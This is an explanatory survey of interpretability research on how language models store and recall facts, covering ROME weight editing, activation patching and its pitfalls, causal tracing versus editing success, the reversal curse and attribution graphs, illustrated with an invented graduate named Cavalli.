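If a middle MLP layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $Wk$. In this version the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token.

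To move Cavalli to Ohfgrgr, an editor would run his name after various random openings and average the resulting keys to get $k_*$. The editor would then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Ohfgrgr" without changing its predictions after "Niels Cavalli is a". The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

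where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key receives a share of the change that depends on its overlap with $C^{-1}k_*$. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is $(1, 0)$. The key $(0, 1)$ is then unaffected, while $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change. A person whose name produces a similar key could therefore change universities along with Cavalli.

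Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for the purpose. After each edit to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, whether it still did when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answer for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Right answer kept for similar subjects |
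|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing the knowledge neurons barely changed GPT-2 XL's answers. Fine-tuning inserted the new fact but damaged many others, whereas ROME mostly avoided this. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him working with a fellow physician. It placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers generally found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

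ROME worked best at the subject's last token, and its edits carried over to reworded prompts best when applied around layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts. But the result shows only that editing a layer can make the model produce a new fact, and the old fact could still have been stored elsewhere. Later work also found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

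The edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that editing a model's output for the Space Needle's location doesn't change its output for Seattle's landmark, and that changing the latter takes a second edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads, so the method isn't limited to transformers.

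### Activation patching and its formula

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its activation from another run and measures the change in output. The corrupted run can use a different prompt instead of noise. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts with the standard example, which pairs the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An auditor runs the Colosseum prompt and inserts an activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the activation carried information about the landmark. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position and for many pairs of prompts.

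The contrast between the two prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several variations on the Colosseum prompt. Patching from an Italian version finds components that handle language. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds components that select which property to recall. None of these experiments would reveal a component that does the same thing in both runs.

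For Cavalli, the auditor could substitute the name of another invented graduate with a different university. This would help find the components that distinguish the two men, but not those that distinguish Ukopnwm from Ohfgrgr, because the model learned both as continuations of the same prompt. Cross-model activation patching avoids this problem by taking the replacement activations from a second model trained without the conflicting claim.

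To compare components, researchers usually express the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen measure of the output, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose this difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. The patch recovers 2 of the 4 points lost to corruption, so the normalized effect is 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch did not change $m$, and a negative value means it pushed the model further from the right answer.

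The result depends on $m$. If the two answers are the only plausible ones, logit differences of 3, −1 and 1 correspond to probabilities of about 0.95, 0.27 and 0.73 for the right answer. Measured in probabilities, the same patch recovers 0.46 of 0.68, or about two-thirds. The formula also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar values. If the clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is 2.8, a random fluctuation of 0.1 counts as half of the total effect.

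### Restoring a component and removing it

An auditor can patch a clean activation into the corrupted run, as in causal tracing, or a corrupted activation into the clean run. The first tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two often give different results.

Suppose components A and B both encode Cavalli's university, and either one is enough for the model to give the right answer. The logit difference is 3 when at least one is intact and −1 when neither is.

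| Starting run | Patch | Logit difference after the patch | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt A | 3 | A doesn't matter |
| Clean | Corrupt B | 3 | B doesn't matter |
| Clean | Corrupt A and B | −1 | Together they are essential |
| Corrupted | Restore A | 3 | A accounts for the whole effect |
| Corrupted | Restore B | 3 | B accounts for the whole effect |

When either of two components is enough to produce a model's answer, an auditor who removes them one at a time will find neither, but restoring them one at a time will identify both. The normalized effects of restoring them add up to 200%, so an auditor can't treat them as shares of a total.

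The opposite happens if the model needs both components. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either component breaks the answer, but restoring the head alone doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's output brings it back, because that output was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

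In the causal tracing experiment, the residual stream at layer 15 also contains everything that the embedding and the first 15 layers contributed at that position, so a large effect there doesn't mean that layer 15 itself retrieved the fact. Path patching can be more specific because it lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which helps show whether two components interact directly.

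After a search has produced a list of components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing the list as a whole. The auditor corrupts every other component, using a wide range of prompts, and checks whether the model still gives the answer. If the model no longer names Cavalli's university, the list is missing something important. If it still does, the listed components are enough, though some may be unnecessary.

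### How the setup changes the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they compared the original method of adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one. With noise, the effect of the MLP layers at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped subjects this peak was hardly visible. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

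Noise may produce activations that never occur in the model's normal use. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in a task where GPT-2 Small has to finish "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name, and on clean prompts they gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full logit difference on swapped prompts but only about half of it on noisy ones. The researchers don't conclude that results from noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

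The choice of metric also affected which position seemed important. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subjects | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has by far the largest effect on probability. Its effect on logit difference is only slightly larger than that of the other tokens when subjects are swapped, and smaller than that of the middle tokens when noise is added. These results suggest that the original experiment made the early site look more concentrated than it was, though they don't refute its existence.

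Meng and colleagues restored groups of neighboring MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. The joint method gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. Several layers may together do something that none of them can do alone, so an auditor who restores ten layers at once can attribute the result only to the whole group.

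The results also depend on which words the auditor corrupts. In the sentence about John and Mary, changing the second "John" revealed few of the heads that copy the name to the output, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method Zhang and Nanda tried.

They recommend swapping subjects wherever possible and measuring the logit difference instead of probability. Probability cannot fall below zero, as logits can, so measuring it can miss components that work against the right answer. On the swapped prompts, the probability of the original answer had already fallen to 0.03 on average, so a harmful component could lower that average by at most 0.03.

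But the logit difference can give false positives. Suppose a corrupted run favors the wrong answer by 1, as in the earlier example, and a patch damages the model so badly that both answers get the same logit. The difference rises from −1 to 0, and the formula gives a recovery of 25%. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of both answers separately to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell. They also warn against counting only whether the top answer changes, because a component can contribute a great deal without changing it, and one that contributes little can change it by chance.

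### Later layers that compensate for a missing component

Redundancy is especially hard to detect when the second component becomes active only after the first is removed. In experiments on factual recall, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the replacement restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit of "Uk" might lower the logit by only 0.6.

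Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in models of several families and sizes, using a broad sample of training text rather than a single task. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, though later layers sometimes compensated for more than the head had contributed. Part of the effect came from small groups of neurons, and part came from the normalization before the output step, which can strengthen the remaining contributions when one is removed.

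Because other components can compensate for a missing one, ablation (removing a component) cannot reliably rule that component out as the source of an answer. If the model still answers "Ukopnwm" after the auditor removes a head, that head may still have supplied the answer in the normal run. An auditor could compare the head's direct contribution to the answer's logit in the normal run with the change in that logit after the head is removed. A large gap would suggest compensation.

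### False positives when patching part of an activation

An attention head or MLP layer may carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers often try to patch only the part that concerns them. They choose a direction $v$ in the activation, a vector of length 1, and change the activation only along it. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, the patched activation on B is

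$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v^{\top}a_A - v^{\top}a_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the output even when the model doesn't use the direction to tell A from B. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. The activations are therefore $(2, 0)$ on A and $(0, 0)$ on B, and neither coordinate explains why the model answers the two prompts differently.

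Now let $v$ be the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of the two activations onto $v$ are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the activation on B. This raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which may change the answer. Replacing the whole activation would have left this coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. The patch can have a different effect because $v$ combines the first coordinate, which differs between the two activations but does not affect the answer, with the second, which can affect the answer but is normally dormant.

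There are many ways to make this error in MLP layers. Their hidden activations are typically four times as wide as the residual stream, or 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The layer's second matrix reduces these to 1,600, so at least 4,800 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. A program trained to find directions that change the answer can easily combine a direction that has no effect with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found such a misleading direction in the task with John and Mary, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the answer, and found others in factual recall.

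They also showed that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME could therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never held the original fact, which is another reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of where the fact was stored.

Patching along a direction can still work. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the position of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the components involved. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. An auditor can also patch the whole component, as in the example above, and be suspicious if the two results differ greatly.

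### Comparing localization methods on a benchmark

By 2025 there were many localization methods, but their developers had usually tested them on different tasks. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared them on common data. The four tasks were completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about object colors, and school-level science questions. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

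One part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. Mueller and colleagues disable everything outside a proposed circuit by replacing the activations there with those from a contrasting prompt, then calculate how much of the model's logit difference remains, using the same kind of ratio as the normalized effect. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the average distance from full recovery. A perfect method would score 0, and randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7.

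Testing every connection by activation patching takes at least one model run per connection, which is impractical for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to it. Repeating this estimate at several points between the two inputs was the best method overall. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the sentence task in all four models, but 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1.

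Exact patching measures each connection's effect directly, but it did not always perform best. It scored 0.02 on the sentence task in GPT-2 Small and 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because the method requires so much computation, which may explain some of the difference. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, and the separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections fail together. The case of A and B is an example.

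The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding the part of an activation that carries a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. Distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions to do this, did best overall. In Llama-3.1, it changed the answer in the predicted way in 74% of tests on the easier science questions, averaged across layers, compared with 69% for selected coordinates of the original vector and 55% for features from a sparse autoencoder. Makelov and colleagues found false positives in this kind of trained search, but they expect fewer in the residual stream, which most of the benchmark's tests use.

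*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both helped find circuits, while nonlinear methods substantially improved results for individual concepts.

These scores are only a rough guide to how well the methods would work in a factual audit. None of the four tasks requires the model to supply a fact without being given possible answers, as the Cavalli prompt does. The science questions come closest, but they list four options. The tests for individual concepts also exclude examples that the model gets wrong, so they don't measure how well a method locates a false claim.

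### Causal tracing beyond next-word prediction

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested whether the early site depends on how a model generates text. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, every position can use information from later positions, so the model can take the question into account while it processes the subject's name.

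In June 2026, Park and Jo compared two such models with conventional ones of similar size, pairing LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B. They followed the original tracing procedure, including the noise, but normalized the effect for each fact because the noise affected some models much more than others. In all four models they found an early site in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and a late site at the position of the answer. Dream could have inherited this pattern because it started from Qwen's weights, but LLaDA was trained from scratch, so inheritance can't explain its early site.

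The early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. Park and Jo used noise and restored groups of layers, so Zhang and Nanda's reservations about sharp peaks apply here too, but they confirmed the location with a gradient-based method and by disabling MLP layers.

They also edited 500 facts at once with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers. In the diffusion models too, edits worked best at the subject's last token, but they became much less reliable when the new answer was longer than one token. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for example, the editor optimizes the change while both words are blank. The model then fills in one word before the other, creating a partial answer that the optimization never covered. Including such partial answers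 in the optimization largely solved the problem. The standard test, CounterFact, had rarely exposed it because about 98% of its answers are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary.

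## How recall works and whether location predicts control, 2023 to 2026

ROME edits facts in the middle MLP layers because causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores activations, had found large effects there. Both the tracing effects and edit success were averaged over many facts. An auditor investigating one claim needs to know whether the layer with the largest tracing effect for Cavalli is also the best one to edit when changing his university. In 2023, researchers tested this one fact at a time and found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect and how well editing that layer worked. Later work on how models recall facts helps explain why.

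### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They selected 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J already completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT can edit GPT-J successfully in layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts tracing pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

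For each fact, the researchers used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer, restored the model and repeated the edit at another, covering nine layers in all. They compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer, which they defined as the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five neighboring MLP layers. They measured success mainly with a rewrite score:

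$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raised the probability of Ohfgrgr from 0.05 to 0.81, it would score 0.8, because the probability rose by 0.76 out of a possible 0.95.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

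ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing may have explained little because there was little variation to explain. But tracing also added little where scores varied more. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. For ROME's success on reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points.

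The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a localization method that sets activations to zero. Hase and colleagues then checked whether the result could be explained by GPT-J spreading each fact so widely that an edit at any layer would reach part of it. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points.

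### Changing the editing task

Causal tracing starts from a noisy version of the subject's name and measures recovery of the right answer, whereas ROME starts from the clean name and promotes a wrong one. Because of these differences, Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task and tested each with four methods (ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five). The table shows the tasks applied to Cavalli, treating Ukopnwm as the original answer, and gives the largest gain in explained variation from any of the four methods.

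| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make Ohfgrgr probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when his name is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make Ukopnwm improbable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make Ukopnwm more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make Ukopnwm probable even though his name is noisy | 3.2 points |

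Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the variant closest to causal tracing, and the link between tracing results and editing success partly returned there. Tracing added about 3 points to the explained variation in editing success with fine-tuning, but only 0.3 with ROME. The researchers attribute the link to the noisy input, because in the other variants it made little difference to change the target answer or to lower its probability instead of raising it. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose a layer for each fact.

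Fact Erasure only requires an edit to lower the probability of the answer. An edit can do this by adding a vector that works against Ukopnwm and leaving the original association in place. This may explain the result for Fact Erasure, which is more surprising because removing a fact would seem to require finding it.

### Where information passes and where to overwrite it

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during recall, and that this may not be the best place to overwrite the fact. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

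Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Uk" and nothing else in GPT-2 XL distinguishes the two universities. Tracing would correctly identify layer 15. If an editor then changes layer 20, which had no role in the original answer, so that it adds 6 to the logit of "Oh", the model will answer "Oh" about 95% of the time, even though layer 15 still adds 3 to "Uk".

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If tracing and editing were unrelated only because the tasks differ, matching the tasks should have restored a strong link, but Fact Forcing, which matches them, restored only a weak one. Hase and colleagues acknowledge there must be deeper reasons. They also find it odd that an edit works at so many layers, since later layers depend on receiving the right input and swapping layers badly damages a model.

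Park and Jo's later experiments on two diffusion language models further support the explanation. They compared tracing effects with editing success across layers and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers well beyond those with large tracing effects. Their two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in Dream, so even consistent results about where recall happens were a poor guide to where edits would work in that model.

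Tracing may be less reliable for identifying a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, traced the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris with three wordings. The result was layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These layers are in a similar region of the model, but an auditor who tried only one wording and reported its layer would have overstated the method's precision.

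Other studies from 2026 disagree about how useful tracing is for choosing where to edit:

- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects generally gave better edits.
- In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers of Gemma3 by less than half a point on the three main measures. They did about 4 points better on a finer test of generalization and about 2 points worse on a finer test of side effects.
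- *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) concerns failures of AI agents rather than facts. Edits confined to the localized layers met every criterion in a Qwen model, where a broader edit failed, but the pattern was reversed in a Gemma model. The researchers' rules for predicting which pattern a new model would follow also failed.

Developers of editing methods still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects a block of layers for each model from the tracing effects of 100 CounterFact prompts. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, because an average can identify a region that works for most facts without predicting the best layer for any one fact.

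The success or failure of an edit at layer 18 therefore doesn't show whether the model stored the original claim there. Knowing where the model recalls Cavalli's university may also be of little help to a developer who wants to change that claim.

### Three stages of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves between token positions during recall. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked the flow of information by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero, and called this method attention knockout.

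On the Cavalli prompt, researchers would block the last position, "of", from attending to "Niels Cavalli" in one group of layers and measure the drop in the probability of "Uk". They would then repeat this for other layers and for the words "studies at University". In the actual experiments, blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the question before it receives the critical information about the subject.

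Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject's name to see what the model had retrieved by then. They measured what share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

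The researchers call this process subject enrichment and found that it depends mainly on the early MLP layers. Canceling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while canceling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This extends earlier causal tracing work, which emphasized the middle MLP layers.

Reading the enriched vector as a list of stored claims could mislead an auditor. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand", which relate to the region rather than to him. Even when an attention layer's output ranked the right answer first, that answer's average rank in the subject's vector had been about 1,000.

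Extraction is the last stage. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. MLP updates did so in 31.3% of prompts, sometimes after an attention layer had already extracted the answer. When the researchers gave the attention layers the subject's vector from before most of the enrichment, extraction fell by up to half.

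Attention heads may store part of a factual association themselves, as well as copy answers that the MLP layers have retrieved. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, at least one head's weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The association between Cavalli and Ukopnwm could therefore be stored partly in an early MLP layer and partly in a late attention head, which would make it less surprising that editing methods can change a fact at many layers.

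The order of the stages is more certain than their boundaries, because the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, and information can reach another position before the layers where the researchers block it.

### Failed attempts to break down the lookup

Subject enrichment is itself a large computation. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain it neuron by neuron. It studied how Pythia 2.8B connects the names of 1,500 athletes to baseball, basketball or American football. Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model usually has to combine the first name and surname to identify the sport.

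For athletes with two-token names, attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then process the combination, after which a linear probe can identify the athlete's sport. Removing the other components in this part of the model had little effect on the result.

They then tested two explanations of the five MLP layers:

1. **Single-step lookup.** Each neuron would detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly add the right sport. But the neurons that directly affected the probe depended on combinations computed by earlier neurons, so the lookup takes more than one step.
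2. **Hash and lookup.** The first layers would give each full name an arbitrary code, and later layers would look up the sport for that code. A probe should then perform no better than chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy improved steadily through the supposed coding layers, which ruled out the strict form of this explanation.

After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up. They suspect there may be little to find, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. A model has to memorize each pairing of athlete and sport, and training doesn't reward arranging them in a way that people can follow. The study covered only one kind of fact, and its 1,500 examples were few compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each layer.

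Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table whose workings remain unknown and studying how later layers use its output. An auditor can still use this approach to check whether the model retrieves a university for Cavalli, but it would not help much with listing everything the weights store about him. The researchers note that without understanding the lookup, it may be hard to verify that an audit has found every fact it supplies.

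### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined the later layers of the same model. They calculated how much each attention head directly adds to the logit of an answer, then divided that amount among the tokens the head attends to. This let them separate the subject's contribution from that of the relation, their term for the rest of the question.

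They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They extract particular properties of the subject whether or not the question asks for them. Some still promote "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** show the opposite ratio. Given a question about a capital, they promote many cities and do not favor the right one.
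- **Mixed heads** draw on both sources and favor the right answer.
- **MLP layers** promote many answers of the requested type, such as sports or countries, without favoring the right one.

These contributions can work together. In a simplified version of the Cavalli prompt, for example, one head might attend to his name and promote both his university and "Palo", from the name of the city where he works. Another head might attend to the question and promote universities in general.

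| Contribution to the logit | "Uk" | "Palo" | Another university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | about 79% | about 11% | about 11% |

With either head alone, "Uk" would tie with a wrong answer at about 47%. Together, the heads make "Uk" clearly the most likely answer, although the relation head holds no information about Cavalli. An auditor who ranks components by their contribution to "Uk" would rank both heads equally and might wrongly conclude that both store the claim. Running the same calculation for graduates of other universities would show that the relation head promotes "Uk" for them too.

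In a similar check, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with those from other subjects, which did not reduce performance on average. Preliminary results suggest that this separation is less clean in larger models. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens.

The additive account makes the override in the earlier example easier to understand. If an answer is a sum, an editor can change it by adding a large enough term almost anywhere in the model. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ROME may do this by inserting a "loud" fact that overrides the old one.

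### The reversal curse

A model may recall Cavalli's university when given his name and still fail to name him when given the university. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, paired them at random, and fine-tuned models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

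Word order in the training text accounts for much of this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly trains a conventional language model to predict B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only in the forward direction, the block of weights needed for the reverse question is zero, so the right name scores no higher than a wrong one.

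The stages of recall lead to a similar conclusion. The early layers enrich the name "Cavalli", and a later head extracts "Uk" from it. Chughtai and colleagues point out that neither step works backwards. The table of input vectors is also usually separate from the unembedding matrix, so a model represents Cavalli differently as an input than as an answer.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. When they trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order, performance on reverse questions improved greatly. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained on both orders answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well. Because those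 models could understand inverse relations, the study attributes the failure to word order.

Recent models still recall facts less reliably in reverse, but the gap is smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, however, none of the 13 models compared did worse in reverse, and nine did better. The paper concludes that models hold the association in both directions but sometimes fail to recall it.

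Another possible explanation for the multiple-choice result is that the model uses only the forward association, from name to university. If the question is who attended Ukopnwm and the options include Niels Cavalli, the model can look up his university from his name and match it to the question. Because the prompt supplies the name, the test also can't show that the model has stored the claim in the reverse direction. Showing that would require the model to produce the name from its weights alone.

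A model trained on a fact in both directions may still store it as two separate entries in its weights. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports evidence of this even in models that no longer fail on reverse questions. One fact can thus have several stored versions, which may conflict. A model could answer "Ukopnwm" when asked where Cavalli studied and also list him among the graduates of Ohfgrgr. To find such a conflict, an auditor has to test both directions for both universities.

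### Attribution graphs

Most of the experiments above examine facts that a model recalls in one step. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced attribution graphs to follow longer chains of computation on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

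Individual neurons are difficult to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the MLP layers made of features, units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognizable concept. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record which features are active.
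2. Add error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, and copy the model's attention patterns without trying to explain them.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature affects other features and the output.
4. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
5. Change the chosen features in the original model and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Dallas that activated a group for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated another group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital groups promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside this two-step route.

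The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A graph like this could help an auditor find which stored claim caused a wrong answer. A model that placed Dallas in California might answer "Sacramento" while storing the right capitals for both states. Editing its claim about Texas's capital would then not fix the error. The shortcut complicates the diagnosis because correcting the claim about Dallas's state might leave the direct connection from Dallas to Sacramento in place.

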